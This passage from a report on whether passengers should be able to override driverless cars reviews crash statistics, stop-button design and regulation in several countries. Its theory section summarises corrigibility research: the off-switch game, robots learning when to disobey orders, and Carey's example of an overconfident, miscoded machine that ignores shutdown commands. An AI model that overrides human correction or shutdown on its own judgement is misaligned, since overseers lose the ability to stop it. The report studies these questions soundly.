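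In the IIHS data the crash rate is 1.28 per million miles. With the illustrative values of s, p and c, an unfiltered override breaks even when f is 1.33, so it would do net harm even if every crash had been the driving system's fault and a passenger could have seen it coming in time to act. But if passengers panicked twice per million miles instead of 20 times, the break-even value of f would fall to 0.13, and the crash rate would no longer rule out a net benefit. Figures for both p and f are missing, and the one for p matters at least as much.

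The real value of f is presumably far below the limit, because other drivers cause many of these crashes. Of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, and a passenger can do little about a car coming up from behind. Waymo's table does not show in how many of the 88 the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

The effect on deaths is harder to measure. The 95% reduction in serious crashes means about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under Waymo's benchmark. That is strong evidence of an improvement, but the count combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

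Even a flawless record over 271 million miles would be compatible both with an override that was well worth having and with one that was useless. If a fleet drives N miles without a certain kind of crash, the 95% upper limit on that crash's true rate is about 3/N per mile. For 271 million miles, that is one crash per 90 million miles. Suppose a mature car has fatal failures at exactly that rate, passengers could notice them, and s is still 0.3. If society counts one death as equal to 120 ordinary crashes, the deaths averted would balance all the harm from panic in the unfiltered example. If panicked passengers also kill people occasionally, the case for the override weakens.

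### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the same trade-off in a more general form, as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

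A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting keeps every positive value of U and replaces every negative value with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse for such a human than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human ever makes a mistake.

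They then let the human make mistakes, more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly that choice depends on the action's real value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second is the loss from being overruled at random, which is larger when the robot has stronger evidence that it is right.

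A simple case, again with illustrative numbers, shows how the game applies to a car. A driving system is about to swerve. A correct swerve gains 1 unit, a mistaken one loses 10, and a person with a veto would stop 90% of mistaken swerves. If the system is right 95% of the time, the veto saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 units per swerve, so it is worth having as long as the person blocks fewer than about 47% of correct swerves. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the veto saves only 0.009 units, and the person can block no more than about 0.9% of correct swerves. The harm formula makes the same comparison between rare mistakes that a person might catch and frequent correct actions that a person might spoil.

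Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car as an example of when a machine should not defer to a person. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

### Obedience as a design choice

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the analysis to a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. They argue that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

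Obedience here is the probability that a robot follows an order. A robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well as one that follows every order, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because the orders give it less information.

These results reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features of the world, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for machines that decide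 when to obey, but that the machines should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

They also propose checking the robot's model by having the robot obey every order for an initial period and record how often the model would have chosen the same action for a first order. If it would not nearly always have done so, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. A carmaker couldn't safely run this test on panicking passengers, but it could compare its software with attentive test drivers in the same way.

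### Where a moving car differs from the models

Pressing the off switch in these models is safe because it produces an outcome of zero. Taking the wheel in the middle of a swerve is unsafe because a half-finished manoeuvre may be worse than completing it or never starting it. The robot in the game can also wait for a human's answer without any loss, whereas a car two seconds from a collision doesn't have time to propose a manoeuvre and wait.

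The human in the game knows the value of the action, but a passenger looking up from a phone rarely does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the machine see different things. If the human sees everything relevant that the machine sees, the machine can always defer without loss. If the machine sees everything the human sees and more, it has an optimal strategy in which it never defers. A car with sensors on every side usually has more information than its passenger, but a passenger who recognises a roadworks crew may know a fact the software has missed, and then neither result applies.

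*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that learns a person's goals from their behaviour will shut down appropriately if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better, and that the machine knows what the person has observed. Panic interventions violate the first condition, and few cars could meet the second, because the car would have to know what a rider had noticed as well as where they were looking.

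These models fit a stop request much better than a steering wheel. The driving system still chooses where to stop, so the result is fairly safe, and the passenger knows things the car doesn't, such as that they feel ill or want to get out. The models therefore give good reason to obey almost any stop request from an adult, but much weaker reason to obey a sudden pull on the wheel. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows this kind of distinction because it defines the desired shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances.

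### When the maker's confidence is misplaced

All these arguments for limiting an override depend on the driving system, or its maker, knowing accurately how often the system is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that is overconfident in its own evaluations will be hard to correct. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that people must sometimes be able to reject a machine's refusal because machines are sometimes wrong too.

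*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses an example to show how much harm overconfidence can do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A programming error gives the machine the wrong goals 10% of the time, and the machine doesn't account for this possibility. In half of those cases, it takes an action that loses 50 units, whatever the person orders. This loss averages 2.5 units per game, more than the 2 units the machine can gain at best, so the expected result is negative. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to follow it, because the faulty machine calculates that it should continue. If the machine has to shut down when told to, a sensible person can get an average of 0.9 units.

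Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems cannot replace a working shutdown button, and suggests relying on one small, verified module rather than on the whole system being correct. Likewise, at least one way of stopping a car should not depend on the judgement of the software that may have failed. But Carey asked only whether some strategy would let the person do well, so the example does not account for panic. A mechanical override that obeyed every passenger would bring back all of p × c.

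An overconfident maker underestimates f in the harm formula. Suppose the maker of the car in the worked example believes that f is 0.02 instead of 0.2. Even the filtered override would then seem to avert only 0.0054 crashes per million miles while causing 0.02, so the maker removes it. If f is really 0.2, removing the override adds a net 0.034 crashes per million miles. If f is really 0.02, keeping it would have added only a net 0.0146. On these illustrative figures, the maker should remove the filtered override only if it is at least 70% sure of its lower estimate. Past mileage can't fully justify that confidence, because a software update or a move onto new roads can raise f across the whole fleet at once.

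## What the law requires

A maker that misjudges how often its driving system fails may leave out an override that its passengers need. Legislators could decide by law whether a car must have one, but few have done so. They have written detailed rules about steering wheels and remote supervisors, but very little about what a moving car should do when a frightened passenger wants it to stop.

For each country, a designer needs to know whether a car may lack a wheel and pedals, whether someone must be able to stop it, and who must supervise it. The answers often come from different laws. Vehicle rules govern what a maker may build, while traffic rules govern who may put the car on the road and who is responsible for it. In the United States, the federal government writes the vehicle rules and the states write most of the traffic rules. The European Union approves types of vehicle, but its member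 countries decide whether and where those vehicles may operate.

### The US brake-pedal rule

American carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). No agency approves a model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The brake standard, FMVSS 135, dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

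On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to keep those two requirements only for cars with "manually operated driving controls". Federal regulations define these as controls that an occupant can reach and use for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the car's steering or speed. NHTSA's parallel proposal about gear selectors, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, uses the same term.

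This definition affects the choice of override. A button that tells the driving system to pull over seems to fall outside it, because the passenger gives one command and the system does the rest. A lone brake pedal is harder to classify because it gives an occupant continuous control over slowing the car. A maker that added one as a safety measure might find that the car had to meet rules written for cars with human drivers. This uncertainty gives makers a reason to prefer a button.

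NHTSA's safety argument for removing the brake pedal is the risk of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers* quotes this phrase from the proposal. In the harm formula, this risk is the harm from false alarms, for which nobody has published good figures. It is probably smaller for a brake than for a steering wheel, since a car that slows in its lane mainly endangers whoever is following too closely.

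A car without a brake pedal would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car, but the distance would be measured from a different point. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that testers would start measuring when the driving system transmits its electronic braking command, whereas in a car with a pedal they start when a foot applies force. The test would therefore cover the brakes but not the decision to use them, so a car would pass if it braked well but a second too late, or if it ignored a passenger's request to stop. NHTSA acknowledged, in a passage that Sidley quotes, that it was leaving open whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario".

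NHTSA "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond. A representative told Jalopnik that the agency expects makers to provide "a means to direct an ADS-operated vehicle to come to a stop". It also expects the method to vary by manufacturer. These expectations are in the explanatory text of a proposal, so they don't bind anyone. For now the agency would rely on its power to investigate and recall cars with safety defects, which it normally uses after a problem has appeared. Later it intends to write performance standards for driving systems.

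For a car that keeps its wheel and pedals, the proposal would loosen some details, such as the type of parking brake allowed, but keep the requirement for a brake pedal. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* confirms that the existing rules on manual brake controls still apply to such cars. The standard requires a pedal that works the brakes, and testers measure stopping distance from the moment a foot presses it, so software that delayed or blocked a press might put the car in breach. An engineer who wants to filter braking in a dual-mode car should get a legal interpretation before building the filter.

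As of early December 2026, all of this was still a proposal. Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* incorrectly reported in July that the agency had already removed the pedal mandate. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told a recent workshop that engineers and lawyers were working on the final rules and that he hoped to issue them soon. Until NHTSA issues them, the 1995 requirements apply.

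### The administrators' objection

The most detailed objection to the proposal comes from AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. It urged NHTSA to keep manual brake controls and to postpone the amendment until the agency had settled how passengers would stop these cars in an emergency.

AAMVA's members deal with cars after crashes and breakdowns. Its main argument is that police and fire crews have always been able to use a car's controls to move or secure it. A car with a dead computer and no controls may be impossible to move. This is a good argument for some manual control, but that control doesn't have to be a pedal within a passenger's reach. A maker could put a brake release and a low-speed towing control behind a locked panel that only emergency crews can open.

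AAMVA also warned that the proposal would create "ambiguity and inconsistency". A car could have one system that works the brakes and a separate passenger control that only signals the car to stop, and NHTSA would not class that control as part of the braking system or set any standard for it. The warning seems right especially for robotaxis, because people ride in several companies' cars and will first look for the stop control when they are frightened. A common symbol and position for the control would help even if regulators let manufacturers decide how the car responds.

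AAMVA's proposal goes further than its evidence supports. AAMVA wants cars to keep internal brake controls and to give manual controls priority in an emergency. But the car would have to either recognize an emergency or treat every press of the brake as one. In the second case, every press would override the car, including those prompted by false alarms. AAMVA's letter does not address this problem.

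AAMVA agreed with NHTSA that no car should depend on a braking signal sent from outside it. It added that anyone who operates a car remotely should hold a driving credential suited to that work, wherever they are.

### Zoox's exemption

A maker that cannot wait for the new rule can apply for a temporary exemption. NHTSA granted one to Zoox in July 2026, covering parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors, lights, windshield wipers and occupant protection. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year, or 5,000 over the two years, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

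The legal test for this exemption concerns the safety of the whole car. NHTSA found that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Under this test, a maker can compensate for a missing brake pedal with better crash protection or a better driving system. NHTSA did not have to decide whether a car without a passenger-operated brake is safer than the same car with one, which is the question that would settle the argument about overrides.

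The most unusual condition is what NHTSA calls enhanced oversight. The agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may update and expand as Zoox's system matures. These tie federal permission to a particular operating domain, which the ordinary safety standards don't do. They also partly guard against a maker's overconfidence in its own system, because the company needs NHTSA's permission to drive in new conditions. How well this works will depend on what evidence NHTSA demands before each expansion.

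Zoox's application also shows how a company can prepare for people outside the car to intervene. The documents on NHTSA's public docket include a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. These cover the situations that worry AAMVA, but with this approach each fire department has to learn each company's procedures.

NHTSA had also proposed a broader, voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which companies would have accepted reporting duties and independent assessors in return for possible exemptions. The agency withdrew it the same day it published the brake proposal. Crowell & Moring report that NHTSA expected "sparse participation", since carmakers had complained that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits. Safety groups had wanted the programme to be compulsory. Without AV STEP, close federal oversight of driverless cars applies mainly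 to companies that need an exemption, and companies that keep the steering wheel in their cars don't need one.

### Tesla's self-certified Cybercab

Tesla did not ask for an exemption for the Cybercab. It notified NHTSA that the car complied with every applicable standard and began carrying the public in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation within a day. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) put the number of cars at about 1,000. (The headline is misleading, since the car has brakes and lacks only a pedal.)

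In its investigation, an audit query, NHTSA is examining the data and reasoning Tesla relied on for the certification, not how well the car drives. According to the agency's document, which WardsAuto quotes, Tesla may have relied on "determinations that certain FMVSS are inapplicable to the Cybercab". In other words, Tesla may have concluded that a requirement for a driver's brake pedal does not apply to a car without a driver.

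That reading has some basis, since the standards assume a driver throughout. But if the pedal requirement already didn't apply, NHTSA would hardly need to amend the standard to remove it, and Tesla's competitor Zoox would not have needed an exemption from it. When NHTSA announced the investigation, it also said that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes revising them.

The outcome may be mild, judging by the precedent. Zoox also certified its own car in 2022, and NHTSA opened a similar review. In 2025 NHTSA closed that review and allowed Zoox to run a demonstration programme, with conditions such as the remote monitoring Zoox had promised. Tesla got an extension until 30 October to answer NHTSA's questions, and by 3 December IT之家 had found no further news. Meanwhile, Tesla planned to add Miami to the service on 10 December.

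A final brake rule would not resolve the whole dispute, because the Cybercab also lacks outside mirrors. Sidley noted in June that NHTSA had yet to propose changes to the mirror standard, though the agency had begun work on a proposal by September. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes a lighting proposal, published on 23 October, that would remove requirements for manual controls from cars that have no driver.

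### Supervision in American law

No federal safety standard requires anyone to watch a driverless car. NHTSA is updating its guidance on remote assistance and on dealing with emergency crews for the first time since 2017, but the guidance is voluntary. States therefore decide what supervision to require, and their rules differ.

California's Vehicle Code is the closest American law comes to a right of override. An autonomous car with an operator must let that person "take control in multiple manners", including through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, and must alert them that the automation has disengaged. The code makes no exception for an operator who is wrong to take over. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the state's regulations require a communication link that lets a remote operator check the car's location and condition and talk to the passengers.

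Texas, where the Cybercab operates, has lighter rules. Since 2017 it has allowed automated cars on its roads with or without a human on board. A 2025 law requires companies running driverless cars commercially to get state authorisation and to declare that the car can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. Like any automatic fallback, this capability covers only failures the system recognises.

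### The Vienna Convention's override clause

Outside the United States, arguments about override usually start with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Britain and most of continental Europe but not the United States or China. Article 8 provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", who must be able to control it at all times.

Governments have amended the convention twice to allow for automation. The first amendment took effect in March 2016 and concerns the driver's duty to control the vehicle. A system that influences how the car drives is compatible with that duty if it either meets international technical rules for vehicles or "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

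The treaty's override clause does not guarantee a human veto over every automated car, because a system can also comply by meeting the technical rules. Those rules may themselves require an override. For example, UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, specifies when the driver's steering and braking must override the system. Where the treaty's clause does apply, it gives the power to override to the driver, not to a passenger in a robotaxi.

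The second amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a car is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on operation. A country can therefore allow cars without drivers, and so without steering wheels, on its roads. But a robotaxi that is lawful in one country gains no right to drive in another, even if both countries have accepted the amendment.

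### The UN rules on driving systems

The convention refers to technical rules that come largely from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. Its working party on automated vehicles agreed on draft rules for automated driving systems in January 2026, and the forum planned to vote on them in June.

The draft has two versions with broadly the same technical content. One is a UN regulation for countries such as Britain, Japan and the EU's members, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars. NHTSA invited comments on the global version through the Federal Register in January. A UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after a vote in favour, so no maker could have had a car approved under it by early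 December. The global version would bind American makers only after NHTSA had turned it into a federal standard through its own rulemaking.

The draft mostly sets goals and lets the maker choose the equipment. The maker has to run a safety management system, document its argument that the car is safe, put the car through tests, and report on how it performs in use. Where a person may take over, the maker also has to show that the handover is safe. This approach would let a maker justify an input filter with evidence, which neither the American brake standard nor California's code clearly allows. Passengers would also find different controls in different cars, unless national authorities agree on something more specific.

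### The European Union

The EU adopted its own rules before the UN did. Since August 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 has set out how a maker gets approval for the driving system of a "fully automated vehicle", roughly Level 4. It covers passenger or goods vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route between hubs, and cars that park themselves in suitable car parks. The 2022 version fell under the EU's small-series scheme, which limits a maker to 1,500 cars of a type each year.

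These vehicles may lack a driver's seat and controls, but the regulation requires them to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in effect a request to stop. NHTSA takes no position on this question. If the maker's safety plan includes a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call that person from inside the car.

The regulation also limits what the operator can do. An on-board or remote operator may ask the car to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, or ask it to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place. The driving system keeps driving throughout. In this report's terms, this EU regulation allows remote assistance but not remote driving.

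Under EU rules, a dual-mode car may change between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so an occupant who grabs the wheel at 35 miles an hour cannot take over the driving. This prevents panic interventions by steering, but it also prevents a justified override when the car swerves to avoid a phantom obstacle. The EU has in effect decided that preventing panic interventions matters more in these vehicles. That choice is defensible if the vehicles are mature, but so few are on European roads that regulators have little data to check it.

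EU approval covers only the vehicle. A company still needs permission from the country where it wants to operate, and Germany was the first member state to pass a general law for this.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has separate rules for two kinds of car. A 2017 amendment covers highly and fully automated cars that have a driver, who may look away but must be ready to take back control. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system manually at any time. This requirement closely follows the override clause in the Vienna Convention.

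A 2021 amendment covers cars with an "autonomous driving function", which need no driver on board. It gives the power to intervene to a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can deactivate the car while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. The car must be able to drive without the supervisor's constant attention, so one person can look after several cars.

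Most contact between the car and the supervisor happens when the car is stuck. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down truck, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, suggest possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor can approve one. After such a stop, the supervisor must also contact the passengers at once and arrange whatever is needed to make the scene safe.

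The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must reject it and remain in, or move to, a minimal risk condition. The law thus requires an input filter, which is easier to justify than a filter on a passenger's steering because the car can fall back on a safe stop and no decision is needed within two seconds. But like any filter that relies on the car's perception of the road, it can fail when that perception is wrong. Deactivation avoids this weakness because the car cannot reject the supervisor's order to deactivate.

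The law suits robotaxis and shuttles better than private cars, because a private owner would have to arrange technical supervision, maintenance and safety checks, which would be expensive for one car. Remote driving falls under a separate ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard close to this report's definition of a mature car. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers chose this standard over one based on the average driver.

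Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A car that depends on an occupant to catch its mistakes therefore doesn't qualify as self-driving, and a maker applying for authorisation can't count such an occupant as a safety measure.

The Act distinguishes two arrangements for authorised cars. In one, a person called the user-in-charge sits where they could control the car but isn't controlling it. The car can issue a "transition demand" telling that person to take over within a set time. Until then, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives. A user-in-charge who takes the wheel unprompted becomes a driver, with a driver's liability. That should discourage needless interventions by people who know the law and have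 time to think, but it is unlikely to affect anyone in a panic.

In the other arrangement there is no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems. The Act does not require a steering wheel for these journeys, and it leaves the details of stopping and oversight to authorisation conditions and licensing regulations. In 2025 the government announced plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

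### China

Chinese rules combine national guidelines with city regulations, and the cities have moved faster. Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, require cars with conditional or high automation (equivalent to Levels 3 and 4) to have a manual driving mode and a driver. A fully automated car (equivalent to Level 5) needs neither, but without a driver it can travel only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate.

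The Ministry of Transport issued national guidelines for commercial services in December 2023, on a trial basis. A taxi with conditional or high automation must carry a driver. A fully automated taxi may instead rely on remote safety officers if the city government agrees and the car stays within a designated area, and the company must have at least one officer for every three cars. No other rule described here fixes a ratio. The ratio is simple to enforce, but it doesn't show whether an officer would notice a car driving into a construction zone. Staying alert while watching three uneventful cars may be as hard as it was for Ford's engineers, who fell asleep watching one.

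The Chinese categories don't fit robotaxis well. A service that works only in mapped parts of a city is Level 4 in SAE's terms, but under a strict reading of the guidelines only a Level 5 taxi could run without a driver on board. Companies have nevertheless run taxis with empty driver's seats under local permits, so a city's permit conditions matter as much to a foreign maker as the national text.

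### The rules compared

A maker could come close to a single robotaxi design for all these places with a car that has no steering wheel, lets any passenger request a stop, and has a staffed remote link through which a person can order it to stop. The car would still need a US exemption until NHTSA issues its final rules, and a separate operating permit almost everywhere. A single dual-mode design is harder, because California requires a car with an operator to hand over control when the operator uses the wheel, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles forbid changing modes while the car is moving.

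| Jurisdiction | May the car lack a wheel and pedals? | Must someone be able to stop it? | Who must supervise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Only with an exemption from the brake-pedal rule; a June 2026 **proposal** would drop that rule for cars without manual controls | NHTSA expects a passenger stop but does not require one | Nobody, apart from conditions attached to exemptions |
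| California | Depends on federal rules | An operator must be able to take control through the wheel or pedals | A remote operator, if nobody is at the wheel |
| Texas | Depends on federal rules | The car must be able to stop itself safely if its system fails | No human on board; the operating company needs state authorisation |
| Vienna Convention | Yes, where domestic law allows driverless cars | The driver, unless the system meets international technical rules | Left to domestic law |
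| European Union | Yes, for approved fully automated vehicles | Occupants must be able to request a safe stop | A remote or on-board operator if the maker's safety plan includes one; national law may add more |
| Germany | Yes, for cars with an autonomous driving function | The technical supervisor, at any time | A technical supervisor, without constant monitoring |
| Great Britain | The 2024 Act does not require them, but vehicle approval rules still apply | Left to authorisation conditions | A licensed operator, if there is no user-in-charge; full system **planned** for late 2027 |
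| China | In Shenzhen, only fully automated cars | A driver on board or, for fully automated taxis, oversight by remote officers | A driver on board, or at least one remote officer for every three fully automated taxis |

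## Stop requests and remote staff

A passenger in a car without a steering wheel can still ask it to stop. Staff in an operations centre can send the car advice or, in Tesla's fleet, briefly drive it. Passengers in Waymo's robotaxis depend on the same methods, even though those cars have steering wheels. These methods are slower than grabbing a wheel and depend on equipment that may be part of the problem. A stop request needs a working driving system, and remote help needs a mobile connection and someone free to answer.

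### From the button to a standstill

Industry groups worked out how a stop button should behave before many driverless cars carried paying passengers. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that a car first look for a place out of moving traffic that it can reach immediately. If there isn't one, the car should make a controlled stop in its lane. It could then turn on its hazard lights and stay there until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to move. A car that may be stopped for a long time also needs a way to stay in place even if the driving system loses power.

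Stopping in the lane is quicker than pulling over. A car that brakes firmly at 3 metres per second squared stops from 15 m/s (about 34 mph) in 5 seconds and 37.5 metres, and from a freeway speed of 30 m/s in 10 seconds and 150 metres. To pull over, the car also has to find a space and perhaps change lanes, and on a stretch of freeway with no shoulder it might have to continue to the next exit.

During that time the passenger needs to know that the button worked. The consortium suggests that the car slow down immediately or announce the stop aloud. If it does neither, a frightened passenger may press the button again or try to open a door.

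The consortium also wants designers to discourage misuse, for example with a warning label, a control that takes two movements to operate, or a position where nobody will knock it by accident. Because these measures can make the button harder to use for someone with a weak grip or poor sight, the consortium asks designers to consider accessibility. It leaves open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop. That would help after an accidental press, but if one passenger pressed the button because another was attacking them, the attacker could cancel the stop.

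### The 2020 best practice

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended that every fleet-managed Level 4 or Level 5 car have an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. Edward Straub, director of the consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE International, explained the two features in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). An emergency stop commands the car to make a controlled stop, after which fleet staff may restart it. An emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, both features should be noticeably different from ordinary trip changes, such as choosing a new route.

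After a passenger triggers an emergency stop, the company decides when the car moves again. This makes sense if the passenger has collapsed or is climbing out into traffic, but someone who pressed the button by mistake may have to wait, perhaps in a live lane, for staff to release the car.

The words "or both" weaken the recommendation, because a company can follow it with a call button alone. The car then stops only if the call connects, someone answers and that person agrees.

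Straub compares the two features to the stop and call buttons in an elevator, whose riders neither control nor supervise it. He expects the driving system to handle driving problems, and passengers to interrupt a trip for reasons "completely unrelated" to the driving. The best practice therefore suits an illness, a fight or a fire in the cabin better than a failure of the driving system, since the button sends its command to the same system that has failed. A maker could provide the independent way of stopping needed in Carey's example by adding a small separate controller that brakes the car in its lane if the car has not begun to slow within a few seconds of the press.

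The best practice is voluntary. The consortium acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected results in traffic. NHTSA still takes no position on how a car should respond to a stop request.

### Where an immediate stop is dangerous

A stop in the lane is fairly safe on most city streets, but in some places it could kill the passenger who asked for it. A car on a rail crossing has to clear the tracks before it stops. In a tunnel, a stopped car can trap the vehicles behind it, and if it is on fire, the smoke can't escape. A passenger may also press the button because of smoke outside, and stopping would leave them in it. Driving systems don't always handle smoke well either. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars on public roads after one of them struggled to get through heavy smoke, Transport Topics reported.

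A stop button makes things worse when passengers need the car to move, such as when someone outside is threatening them or trying to break in at a red light. A human driver could pull away, even at some risk of injuring the attacker, and take responsibility for it. If a driving system always stops for a person in front of it, an attacker can easily hold the car in place by standing there.

Railways have faced the same problem. The traditional emergency cord braked the train wherever it was. On many modern trains, the alarm goes to the driver, who can delay the stop until the train is out of a tunnel or at the next station. Under the European Union's technical rules for passenger trains, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the brakes come on automatically, and can override that braking. When the train is leaving a platform, the alarm stops it at once, because somebody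 may be caught in a door.

A car could follow a similar rule. It would acknowledge the request immediately, take a limited time to leave a dangerous spot, and stop in its lane when the time ran out. Rail crossings and tunnels are already on the map, so the maker could list most of these spots in advance.

On a train, a trained driver decides whether to delay the stop and can usually judge the track ahead independently of the emergency in the carriage. In a robotaxi, the driving system would be granting itself the delay when it might be the cause of the alarm, so a timer outside that system would have to enforce the limit.

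### A child or a drunk passenger in command

In Safe Autonomy's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Koopman asks who should be able to override a self-driving car's safety behaviour. A human driver can override the normal rules in an emergency and accept the consequences, but a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can take that responsibility. An eight-year-old riding alone should probably not be able to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop if the car is driving into flood water, or to get a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke.

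Drunk adults raise the same difficulty. A company could disable the override for drunk passengers, or a legislature could forbid drunk people from riding in a car that has one. Either would remove much of the benefit for people who use a robotaxi because they shouldn't drive. Requiring a qualified driver on board would do the same for people who can't drive.

Koopman expects remote staff to settle some of these cases, but warns that they are expensive and that passengers may wait too long for an answer. In a natural disaster, many passengers would need help at once, and on New Year's Eve staff would have to screen requests from many people who had been drinking. Koopman concludes that no policy will be perfect, but that not setting a consistent policy is also a choice.

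Designers can simplify part of the problem by restricting each command according to the harm it could do if the passenger is wrong. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes and carries some risk of a rear-end collision, so a child or a drunk adult can reasonably be allowed to stop the car. Unlocking the doors beside moving traffic, or sending the car into smoke it would normally avoid, can kill people, so those commands need a check on the situation or the person. The car should probably refuse to open its doors until it has stopped. A cabin fire is the hard case because passengers may not have time to wait for the check.

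In comments to California's utilities regulator, Tesla (2026) favoured letting older minors ride alone, subject to a minimum age and restrictions that loosen as they mature. It accepted that younger children might not stay seated, follow instructions from remote staff or explain what was wrong in an emergency. A child who can't explain the problem needs a stop button more than an adult does, because an emergency call works only if the caller can describe what is happening.

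### When the car did not stop

Robotaxi companies' controls fit the best practice to varying degrees. Waymo has stop buttons in the car and in its app, and a line to its support staff. Zoox passengers can talk to its supervision centre at any time, which makes that link a form of emergency call. Tesla's supervised service in California has a human driver. Tesla told the state's regulator that passengers in this service can reach its staff through a "Support" button on the car's screen or in the app, and that the car opens a call automatically when it detects a safety-critical incident. Passengers in Austin can also ask for help and talk to remote staff.

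A stop button does not guarantee that the car will stop. Smiley's *Going in circles* retells the story of Mike Johns, whose Waymo kept circling a parking lot. The stop button "seemingly" didn't work, and Johns had to contact Waymo's support staff to get the car stopped. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish why the button failed. Smiley, who has worked on monitoring software for machines, sensibly concludes that a button inside the car should not need an internet connection.

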